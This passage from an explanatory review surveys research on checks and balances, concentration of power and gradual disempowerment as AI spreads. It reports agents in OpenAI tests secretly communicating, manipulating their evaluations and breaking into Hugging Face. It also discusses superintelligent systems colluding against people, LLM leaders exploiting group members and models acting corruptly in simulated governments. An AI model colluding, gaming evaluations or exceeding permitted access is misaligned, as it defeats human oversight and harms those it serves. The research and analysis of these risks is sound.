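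| AI | Manipulate choices | Move faster than regulators | Disrupt markets | – |

The framework's entries for AI are mostly ways of doing harm. A system that manipulates voters weakens them without restraining anyone else. To act like one of Madison's branches of government, an AI system would need an interest that conflicted with its owner's, and a company that can retrain its model can often remove such an interest. For now, asking who controls a system is usually clearer than treating it as a separate player, though that could change as systems become harder to replace or overrule. The framework assigns no payoffs, so it can help a government notice a missing check but cannot predict who would win a dispute.

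Some checks work only when people can see the harm. In 2020 the British government used an algorithm to assign grades to school-leavers whose exams the pandemic had cancelled. It marked down pupils from disadvantaged schools, and after a public outcry the government went back to teachers' assessments. Pupils could see their grades, and an alternative was ready. By contrast, a widely used American health-care algorithm underestimated the needs of Black patients because it used past spending to measure need. Patients who got too little help had no easy way of knowing why, and researchers had to uncover the bias.

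Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues propose a mixture of local and central controls. Communities could veto the use of an AI system in their area, and permission for AI to make certain decisions would expire unless somebody renewed it. An expiry date shifts the burden of winning a vote from the system's opponents to its supporters. Centrally, independent bodies could demand documents, and the law could keep AI out of decisions such as criminal sentencing. Public AI infrastructure would make governments less dependent on companies. The paper also warns that the number of committees may grow while decisions are delayed.

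### A monopoly on intelligence

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, argues in *All Watched Over* (2026) that "no party should have a monopoly on intelligence", whether it is a government, a safety-conscious laboratory or a well-meaning AI system. He is responding partly to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who had suggested, with much uncertainty, that AI systems might one day decide how to distribute resources among people. Barak compares this to living under a benevolent dictator. He attributes the United States' 250-year survival to its checks and balances, since not all of its presidents have been exceptionally virtuous or brilliant.

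Barak is inspired by the Californian hobbyists of the 1970s, who wanted small, cheap computers in place of corporate mainframes and helped start the personal computer revolution. But he accepts that AI is moving the other way, because more intelligence requires ever larger data centres. He therefore thinks power will probably become concentrated unless people and legislators choose otherwise, and he doubts that a centralised system could later create a decentralised one. He argues in the essay for dispersing power but gives no detailed plan for doing so.

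Others argue that AI is too dangerous for many parties to hold. Barak replies that governments have often used threats to take away people's freedoms, including real ones such as the many Soviet spies of the McCarthy period. The strength of his reply depends on the danger. Other holders of AI could resist a company that tried to rig elections, but they might be unable to stop someone who released an engineered virus. If each holder had a 1% chance a year of causing a disaster that nobody else could stop, ten holders would bring the yearly risk to nearly 10%. Spreading AI among many holders is therefore most useful against abuses that others have the time and means to block.

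### How large a group can hold its leader to account

*The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026) calculates how large a group can become before its members lose control of their leader. In the model, people or AI agents share a fixed cost and let a leader make decisions for them. In a larger group, each member bears less of the cost, but the leader loses less when one member leaves.

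For example, farmers might share an irrigation system that costs *κ* = 30 a season. A group of *m* farmers, including the leader, splits the cost equally. In a group of 3, each pays 10, and if one leaves, the other two pay 15. In a group of 10, each pays 3, and one departure raises each share to only 3.33. In general, a departure costs the leader an extra *κ*/(*m* − 1) − *κ*/*m* = *κ*/(*m*(*m* − 1)) in every later season.

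The leader can cheat a member, perhaps by taking some of her water, and gain *d* each season. Members can leave only at the end of a term of *L* seasons. After each season, the arrangement continues with probability *δ*, so later seasons count for less. Cheating one member throughout a term gains the leader an expected *d*(1 − *δᴸ*)/(1 − *δ*).

At the end of the term, the cheated member notices and leaves with probability *α*. Nobody replaces her, so the leader's expected loss is *αδᴸκ*/(*m*(*m* − 1)(1 − *δ*)). He stays honest if this loss is at least as large as the gain. Cancelling 1 − *δ* from both sides and rearranging gives the condition for an accountable group:

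*m*(*m* − 1) ≤ *ακδᴸ* / (*d*(1 − *δᴸ*))

If *δ* is 0.9, *L* is 2, *d* is 1 and *α* is 0.8, the right-hand side is about 102. A group of 10 meets the condition (10 × 9 = 90), but a group of 11 does not (11 × 10 = 110).

| Chance that a cheated member notices and leaves (*α*) | Seasons in a term (*L*) | Right-hand side | Largest accountable group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2 | 102.3 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 25.6 | 5 |
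| 0.8 | 8 | 18.1 | 4 |

Leaders of larger groups can therefore get away with cheating when members seldom notice it or have to stay for a long time.

Groups can also be too small. If each member loses *ℓ* a season by handing over decisions, joining is worthwhile only when *m* is at least *κ*/(*κ* − *ℓ*). With *ℓ* at 20, the minimum is 3 members, so in the first case in the table, 100 farmers would need between 10 and 33 groups. Such a system is polycentric, meaning it has several largely independent centres of decision. With *ℓ* at 28, a group would need at least 15 members to be worth joining, which is too many for it to be accountable.

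The formula includes only one punishment, the loss of a single member. As Mukhopadhyay and colleagues point out, audits, courts or a mass departure could keep the leader of a much larger group honest. But if a new member replaced the departed one after two seasons, the largest accountable group in the first case would shrink from 10 members to 4.

The result also depends on how a leader benefits from members. A company that earns $20 a month from each subscriber loses that $20 a month when one leaves, no matter how many others it has. The model therefore fits cooperatives and alliances that share costs better than it fits companies that sell AI agents.

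### Groups that grow, split and form again

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues tested the idea in five matched pairs of simulations, each with 30 agents based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. In one simulation of each pair, all 30 agents began under a single leader. In the other, they began independently, and one volunteer became the first leader. Each simulation lasted 20 terms of five rounds. Given the chosen costs and gains, a group was worth joining only with at least 3 members and accountable only with at most 7. An agent whose leader exploited it always left at the end of the term but could later get the chance to return.

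In every simulation, two or more groups of 3 to 7 members coexisted at some point, and this happened in 117 of the 200 terms. None of the simulations settled into a lasting pattern. Agents joined larger groups to save money, then left to join or start other groups after leaders exploited them. Some groups grew to 14 members before breaking up.

| | One leader at the start | No leader at the start |
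|---|---|---|
| Terms with at least two groups of 3 to 7 | 55% | 62% |
| Members' rounds that involved exploitation, after the first term | 52.9% | 42.2% |
| Leaders' share of the gains from cooperation | 104.4% | 91.9% |

A share above 100% means that the other members, taken together, would have done better alone. Members gained overall in all five simulations that began without a leader, but lost in four of the five that began with one. Five pairs of simulations are too few to estimate the difference precisely, but having several leaders to choose from did not guarantee that members would gain overall.

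The researchers then gave a larger model, GPT-6 Sol, the same decisions that Luna had faced. Luna volunteered to lead in 97% of cases and Sol in 99%. As leader, Sol chose to exploit further members in 42% of cases and Luna in 32%, although Luna targeted a larger share of the group when it did so. Even in groups of 3 to 7, where the formula predicts honesty, Sol chose to exploit further members in 31% of cases and Luna in 21%.

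The models' written explanations suggest why they differed. In cases where Sol exploited members and Luna did not, Luna mostly wrote about the higher costs that would follow if members left, while Sol more often mentioned finding replacements. The simulation allowed replacement, so Sol's reasoning fitted the situation better than the formula did. But Sol was responding to situations that Luna's choices had created, so the comparison does not show how a society made up only of Sol agents would develop.

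### If AI systems side with one another

*Gaming the Future*, a book from the non-profit Foresight Institute, proposes creating many different AI systems to restrain one another, much as the branches of the American government do. According to the book, people would benefit as long as all dealings are voluntary. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, argued in 2022 that 20 superintelligent systems would naturally cooperate with one another and leave humanity out. They might read each other's code and bind themselves to a joint plan, while people could neither do the same nor check what the systems had done.

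Suppose two AI systems and humanity divide 90 units, and all three get 30 as long as the two systems restrain each other. If the systems could trust each other, they might take 40 each and leave humanity 10. Plotters usually face a commitment problem because either may betray the other later, which protects everyone else. That protection might disappear if AI systems could verify each other's intentions. One critic of the book says people could end up like cats, which get humans to feed them but cannot stop humans from cooperating to spay them.

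Agents have already coordinated against the people testing them. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) describes how, in July 2026, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests found an unauthorised way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, divided up tasks and tried to manipulate their evaluations. About 700 helped break into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face to learn how the evaluation worked. These agents were all in one company's tests and had similar goals, so the incident is weaker evidence about systems with opposed interests.

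Developers can make such cooperation harder. The researcher Eric Drexler has proposed using diverse systems to suggest answers and criticise each other's, giving each only the information it needs, and running them without memory of earlier tasks. A system without memory cannot reward a partner for keeping quiet on an earlier task. Törnberg suggests that the agents that review research should have different operators, record their judgments before seeing anyone else's and, where possible, run on different families of models.

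People could also reward a system for exposing a plot. In the example, they could offer 45 to whichever system revealed it. If the other system still got 30, people would keep 15, more than the 10 the plot would leave them. This would work only if the systems had not yet bound themselves to the plot. Drexler's measures have a drawback too. Memory and shared information make systems more useful, so companies may not give them up unless they are already worried about collusion.

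### If one party is too strong to check

The strongest AI system, or the company that controls it, might become too powerful for all the others together to restrain. Madison's remedy was to divide the strongest branch of government before that happened. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues propose setting triggers in advance, such as a level of market concentration at which regulators step in. Acting early matters because, as in the example of the president, resistance stops being worthwhile once the chance of success is too low.

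Other designs separate powers within the agent economy. In *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026), agents with different owners make the rules for their shared work, ordinary software carries them out, and people settle disputes and penalise the owners of agents that misbehave. The rules are smart contracts, programs on a public blockchain that run automatically. Anyone can read them, even if nobody can follow the reasoning of the agents that wrote them. The agents cannot change the most basic contracts.

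This design makes it harder for one agent to escape the rules, but Ruan and Zhang concede that it "requires at least one honest branch". If most agents and the human judges were corrupt, nothing in the system would stop them. The design also assumes that four official agents are trustworthy, including one that runs debates and one that turns decisions into code. If one company's model ran many of the agents, a flaw in that model could affect several branches at once. Ruan and Zhang have not yet reported results from their planned experiment, which has 200 agents and brings in 15 hostile ones halfway through, five of which vote as a bloc.

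*I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (S P and Kumaraguru, 2026) tested three simplified systems of government, with AI agents playing institutions such as a treasury, a central bank and a parliament. The systems, labelled communist, socialist and US federal, differed in how concentrated executive power was, who oversaw whom and how the economy was coordinated. A separate AI model looked for corruption in the transcripts. The table gives the share of simulations with a direct abuse of authority or a corrupt exchange, for four of the six models.

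| Model | Communist | Socialist | US federal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 75% | 30% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10% | 0% | 60% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100% | 80% | 100% |

For GPT-5 mini and Claude, the structure made a large difference, but the system modelled on the United States did worse than the socialist one. Judging by the percentages, each combination was simulated only about ten times, and the three systems differed in several ways at once, so the experiment cannot show which features helped. In a further test with GPT-5 mini, the pattern of failures stayed broadly similar without the political labels. Simple safeguards reduced corruption in some settings but did not reliably prevent severe cases.

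Qwen3.5-4B was corrupt every time, and S P and Kumaraguru conclude from this that sufficiently capable models can overwhelm any structure. But Qwen3.5-4B is a small model, and the far more capable Claude Sonnet 4.5 was much less corrupt. Even the larger Qwen3.5-9B did slightly better. More likely, some models follow rules badly whatever the structure. The objection that the strongest AI would escape every check is still plausible, but this experiment provides little support for it.

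### When nobody is left to refuse

Soldiers can frustrate an illegal order, and Fisher (2025), in *Liberty by Design*, points out that employees of ministries and companies may also refuse unethical tasks or report them to the public. Fisher warns that full automation would remove these restraints. Formal checks would suffer too, because without such reports a legislature may not learn of abuses it could block.

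Fisher proposes that legislatures and courts use AI to extend their own oversight, with people still in charge. Suppose an automated ministry makes 100,000 decisions a year, 50 of them illegal, and a parliamentary committee's staff can examine 500. If they choose at random, they would find one illegal decision every four years on average. Suppose an AI system then reads every decision, catches 90% of the illegal ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags about 1,045 decisions, of which 45 are illegal. By examining 500 of the flagged decisions, the staff would find about 22 illegal ones a year.

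This could more than make up for the loss of a few whistleblowers, but only if the committee can see the ministry's complete records and has a system that the ministry does not control, preferably from a different supplier. Even then, finding an illegal decision after the event is less useful than having an official who refuses to carry it out.

Researchers can also measure how many parties must take part before an AI system can act. In *AuthorityLens*, Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) examined 13 settings of three coding agents, which write and run software. They listed 599 consequential outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the agent's workspace, and identified the smallest group that could bring about each one. When OpenAI's Codex is set to ask for the user's approval, it can bring about 318 of these outcomes alone and needs the user for another 279. With full access, it can bring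 about all 599 alone.

Restricting an agent or adding another does not always divide authority. The planning mode of OpenCode, another coding agent, limits direct editing of files, but the agent can make the same changes by running commands. It can therefore achieve the same 537 outcomes alone in planning mode as in ordinary mode. A second agent with the same permissions as the first adds no check, because either can act without the other. A reviewer adds a check only if the agent cannot proceed without its approval.

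Codex also has a setting in which an AI reviewer takes the user's place. Chen and colleagues give both settings the same separation score, an average of 1.47 participants per outcome, because both require the same number of parties. By Madison's standard, the two settings could be very different. The user has a motive to refuse a harmful action because she could lose her files. The AI reviewer has nothing comparable to lose and may miss the same problems the agent misses.

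## How shifts in the economy, the state and culture reinforce or offset one another

Legislatures can restrain companies, and voters can restrain legislatures, only if these checks do not weaken together. Most models so far cannot show whether they will, because each covers one arena (the economy, the state or culture) and holds the others fixed. In practice, lower wages can weaken the unions that lobby for labour laws, and weaker labour laws can lower wages further.

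Suppose automation directly reduces citizens' economic influence by 10 points on a 100-point scale. Each economic point they lose reduces their political influence by half a point, and each political point they lose reduces their economic influence by 0.8 of a point, because tax and labour laws become less favourable to them. The initial loss of 10 points then leads to a political loss of 5, a further economic loss of 4, a further political loss of 2, and so on. The economic losses add up to 16.7 points.

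| Case | Political points lost per economic point lost | Economic points lost per political point lost | Total economic loss | Total political loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy alone | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Weak links | 0.5 | 0.8 | 16.7 | 8.3 |
| Strong links | 0.9 | 0.9 | 52.6 | 47.4 |
| Very strong links | 1.1 | 1 | Everything | Everything |
| Losses provoke resistance | −0.5 | 0.8 | 7.1 | A gain of 3.6 |

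The total economic loss is the direct loss divided by 1 minus the product of the two links. Once that product reaches 1, successive losses stop shrinking. In the last row, workers who lose income become more active in politics and win some of it back. Much of the dispute about AI and human influence is over which row is most accurate.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that the links between the economy, the state and culture are strong and mostly harmful. It holds that institutions have served people partly because they needed people to function. Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the American economy, and most can spend only because they earn wages. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Ideas have depended on people to pass them on, so a creed that ruins its followers tends to die out with them. If AI systems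 could write, recommend and repeat ideas among themselves, such a creed might outlast its followers.

The argument is that firms, ministries and individuals hand AI one job after another because it does each one better, and those that refuse fall behind. This requires neither a plot by AI systems nor a sudden jump in their abilities.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but lose their share of influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Suppose total spending is 100 and people control 90 of it. Spending then grows to 1,000, with people controlling 200 and AI systems directing the rest. People are more than twice as rich, but their share of spending has dropped from 90% to 20%. If land goes to bidders in proportion to their spending, people's share of land drops by the same amount. Entertainment might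 become almost free while food and housing become hard to afford.

### Remedies that move the problem elsewhere

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the channels through which the state might restrain the economy, and public opinion might restrain the state, can also spread harm from one system to another. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their profits to influence both laws and attitudes. A remedy in one system can also increase reliance on another.

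Redistribution is their main example. Suppose a household earns 50 until AI takes over its work, and the government then taxes AI companies and pays the household 60. The household is 10 better off, but its outside option has fallen from 50 to 0, so an official can take away its whole income by stopping the payment. The government gains this leverage just as it stops needing the household's taxes, which is the weakness that the rentier-state argument describes.

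Giving households shares in AI companies would help, because dividends do not depend on a yearly budget vote, though they still depend on the state enforcing ownership. A worker who loses her savings can rebuild them from her wages, but someone who lives on dividends and loses her shares has no income left to rebuild from. Citizens would therefore do best to secure ownership rights while the state still needs its citizens, and *Position* favours taxing AI early for the same reason.

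Cultural remedies have similar trade-offs. A law against manipulative AI content protects people from companies, but it gives officials more say over what people may read. More direct democracy gives citizens more control over the state, but it also makes the state more vulnerable to whoever shapes their opinions.

*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the spiral starts in culture, because culture gives people the values they use to govern everything else. Its evidence is the influence of social media algorithms on politics. But firms can automate to cut costs without any prior change in values, so the economy is at least as likely a starting point. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) suggests that governments might react too late because they hurry to rescue industries that visibly collapse and neglect the slow decline of people's role in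 the economy. In its scenario, elections continue for decades while representatives approve recommendations that no human can understand.

### Carvalho's three amplifiers

*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) explores a worst case in which three mechanisms amplify the effects of AI. Carvalho sums up the problem as "Humans vs Humans" and worries more about the people who control AI than about AI itself.

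The first mechanism is concentration. Governments that want growth and fear foreign rivals exempt AI companies from rules on land, energy and data, lend them money and protect them. The companies can then buy suppliers and customers more cheaply than other buyers can. They can also raise prices once clients have dismissed their staff and cannot easily go back to human workers. Carvalho accepts that this danger shrinks if advanced AI is cheap to build, though companies that sell applications could still become dominant.

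Mutual dependence can break down without wealth becoming concentrated. A feudal lord was far richer than his peasants, but he needed them to grow his food, and he needed a steward, a clerk and a blacksmith. The owner of a car factory today needs workers and customers. If he could convert the factory to make robots that farmed his land and ran his house, he would need neither, and the state would have no sales or wages to tax there.

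The remaining mechanism is a fall in human skill, which gives firms another reason to automate. If a program that used to beat half of all programmers now beats 85% of them, fewer students learn to program, so the same program might beat 95% of the next generation without improving. People who skip basic work may also fail to develop the judgment it teaches, and they have fewer skilled colleagues to learn from and fewer working adults to imitate.

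The board game Go offers some evidence against this spiral. After the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, players studied its moves and changed how they played, and in 2023 one of them beat a top program by exploiting its weaknesses. But Go players still have a reason to improve because they compete with one another, while an accountant whose clients have all switched to AI has no such reason.

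Kulveit and colleagues describe an economy that could boom by the usual measures while people lose influence over it. Carvalho thinks GDP could shrink instead. Part of the fall would come from how GDP is measured, because it mostly counts what people sell, and the factory owner's robots would produce food and services that never reached a market. The rest would be a real loss, as people without work lost skills and income. The prediction is hard to accept in full, because an owner who wanted new medicines or faster chips would still need thousands of specialised suppliers, and so would the robots.

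His remedies include choosing some legislators by lot, so that money has less influence over who holds office, and judging mergers by how much of the economy one owner would control. An investor could buy 51% of a $100 billion company. That company could buy 51% of ten companies worth $10 billion each, and each of those could do the same with ten companies worth $1 billion. The investor would then control firms worth $300 billion but be entitled to only 30% of their profits. Such competition policy would limit concentration but do little to preserve skills or make owners need workers.

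### Would anyone stay in charge?

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-enabled coups*, doubts that everyone would lose power together. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he argues that if AI does all the work, the income goes to the owners of capital, who are people, and AI systems could invest it for them. If AI systems somehow earned wages, governments could tax them. He therefore expects a few owners, executives and officials to gain extreme power. He guesses that everyone losing power despite developers having solved AI alignment is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

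Kulveit replied that people at the top can keep their titles and lose control. English kings once decided customs duties and spent the proceeds. The British tax office still collects money in the king's name, but he has little say in how much it collects or where the money goes. A reader objected that kings did not lose power quietly, since Parliament fought one, executed him and later drove out another. The example is therefore better evidence that formal and real authority can separate than that this can happen unnoticed. A manager who approves an AI system's proposals without reading them is a closer parallel, but she can usually replace the system if she finds out it serves her badly.

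### A loyal AI for everyone

Davidson also suggests that everyone could have an AI system that represents their political interests, and Kulveit and colleagues themselves recommend developing such delegates. In an online discussion, *the risk of gradual disempowerment from ai*, a commenter tries to identify where the two sides disagree. Sceptics might think that most people would never get a loyal AI, or that loyal AI would not be enough even if everyone had one.

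Kulveit mainly argues that giving people AI representatives would not be enough, because companies and states would have them too. He imagines that people now have 60% of the world's agency (its capacity to pursue goals), while companies and states have 20% each. The table starts from his figures and adds invented effects of AI.

| Effect of AI | People | Companies | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 20% | 20% |
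| Triples people's agency only | 82% | 9% | 9% |
| Triples everyone's agency | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Triples people's agency and multiplies that of companies and states by nine | 33% | 33% | 33% |

People keep a majority of agency only if AI multiplies their agency by more than two thirds as much as it multiplies organisations' agency. Kulveit expects organisations to gain more because they can afford more computing power, and stronger agents already get better deals. Companies today also rely on human brains, so a clever opponent can outwit them, but AI would remove that limit. A company's agents can also share information and work towards one goal, while millions of personal agents each serve a different person. Kulveit thinks personal agents would still help people a little, but that people would also need a state committed to empowering its citizens.

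His split treats organisations as people's rivals, although people own companies and elect governments. If a company's AI obeys its shareholders, its gain is a gain for some people, so the result is inequality rather than a loss for everyone. Personal agents might also coordinate better than he expects. If a company overcharges ten million customers by $5 each, they rarely organise today, because joining a claim takes time worth more than $5 to each of them. Their agents could recover the $50 million in an afternoon if the law allowed it.

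### Resistance and slow adoption

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that *Gradual Disempowerment* contains only feedback that makes matters worse, so that in its account society slides towards catastrophe and hardly anyone fights back. He points to the American screenwriters who went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI, and notes that the workers AI displaces are often skilled professionals, who may organise more easily than weavers did. He also expects countries to diverge, because Europe's protections for workers and the Chinese Communist Party's control of the economy would each change how AI spreads.

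Kulveit and colleagues consider revolt but expect AI surveillance to prevent it, an assumption similar to that of a repressive state in the revolt model. Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of the Luddites and the Swing rioters were often short-lived. His examples make it plausible that losses provoke resistance, but do not show that the resistance is strong enough to offset the losses.

Others expect adoption to be slow enough for institutions to adapt. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor restate this view in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. After a laboratory improves a model, somebody has to turn it into a product, users have to learn to use it, and organisations and laws have to change. Air traffic control still runs on mid-20th-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks. Each step gives people a chance to set conditions, however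 fast the models improve.

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, but it has since raised more in donations than professional canvassers. Their point about adoption has held up better, since most companies still use AI agents in limited ways.

Slow adoption does not by itself refute *Gradual Disempowerment*, which assumes gradual change. If citizens lost 3% of their remaining influence each year, no single year would look like a crisis, but they would lose 60% in 30 years. Davidson thinks a slow process gives people time to understand the problem and respond, but their ability to respond depends on how much power they still have when they notice it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) calls disempowerment permanent only if people have lost both their influence and every realistic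 means of restoring it. A country that kept fair elections, independent courts and officials who could run a ministry without AI might recover even from a large loss.

### A simulated society

*Toward Simulating Networked Societies with Formal Institutions Using AI Agents* (Richards, Cowser and colleagues, 2026) models a society in which wealth and political power change together. Each of the 20 members has tokens to spend in every round. A member can keep a token, give it to somebody to make them richer, or use it to attack somebody and steal wealth. Richer members' tokens have more effect. The members are simple programs that imitate how people play this game, not language models. Institutions are extra players that collect fees, punish attacks and hand money back.

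In one experiment, wealth started out about as unequal as in Great Britain, with a Gini coefficient of 0.59. A government designed to give equal weight to wealth and equality lowered the coefficient to about 0.20 in 30 rounds and left society 38% richer than with no government. But the six richest members, who began with over 76% of the wealth, did worse under this government.

The researchers then let members choose between two institutions that both started with nothing. One redistributed in a way meant to reduce inequality, and the other paid members back in proportion to their fees.

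| | Equalising institution | Proportional institution | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support among the lower class | 69.8% | 22.1% | 8.1% |
| Support among the middle class | 2.0% | 42.2% | 55.9% |
| Support among the upper class | 1.5% | 55.7% | 42.9% |
| Support among all members | 39.2% | 34.5% | 26.3% |
| Institution's share of society's wealth | 3.8% | 13.9% | – |

The equalising institution had more supporters than its rival but less than a third of its wealth, and it usually lost when the two fought. Even so, society ended up richer and less unequal with both institutions than with neither. Over 80 rounds, society's wealth grew about 63-fold rather than 44-fold, and the Gini coefficient rose to 0.64 rather than 0.72.

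Richards and colleagues warn that very different models can produce the same results, so a simulation cannot prove a theory. Their own simulation leaves out culture and the automation of work. It illustrates how unequal wealth can cause a more popular institution to lose, but it cannot show how much AI would add to that problem.

### Limits of equilibrium forecasts

The same simulation shows why the same conditions can lead to different outcomes. When one of the two institutions attacked anyone outside it, 87% of members joined it for safety. It then had few people left to rob, and society prospered. But if the other institution was already strong, it usually stopped the attacker from rising. Predicting the outcome therefore requires knowing which institution became strong first, as well as the rules and payoffs.

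A fast transition may never reach equilibrium. Suppose the tax rate needed to keep citizens' incomes steady rises by 5 percentage points a year, and each year the legislature closes a fifth of the gap between that rate and the actual one. The gap remaining after each year's correction grows until it levels off at 20 points, and it stays there as long as the required rate keeps rising at that pace. An equilibrium model would calculate the required rate correctly for each year, but its prediction of the actual rate would eventually be 20 points too high.

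Most of these models also take people's preferences as given, but culture changes them. Suppose someone values the convenience of letting an AI system run her affairs at 5 and the control she would give up at 8, so she refuses. If years of relying on AI reduce the value she places on control to 4, she accepts, and may be glad she did. An equilibrium model can predict both choices given her preferences at the time, but it cannot determine which preferences should count when judging whether she is better off.

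Nobody has measured how strongly the economy, the state and culture affect one another. In the example at the start of this section, a direct loss of 10 points becomes 50 if the product of the links is 0.8 and 100 if it is 0.9, so a small error in estimating that product can change the predicted loss from serious to total. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP separately from those of labour and capital, the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the complexity of legislation. These measures would be useful warnings, but citizens may have wanted a law that is complicated.

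Forecasts can also change what they predict. Jedlička compares them to a rumour that a bank is about to fail, which can ruin a sound bank once enough customers believe it. A forecast that human skills will soon be worthless could persuade students to stop acquiring them, but a forecast that citizens will lose their influence could persuade them to use it while they still have it.
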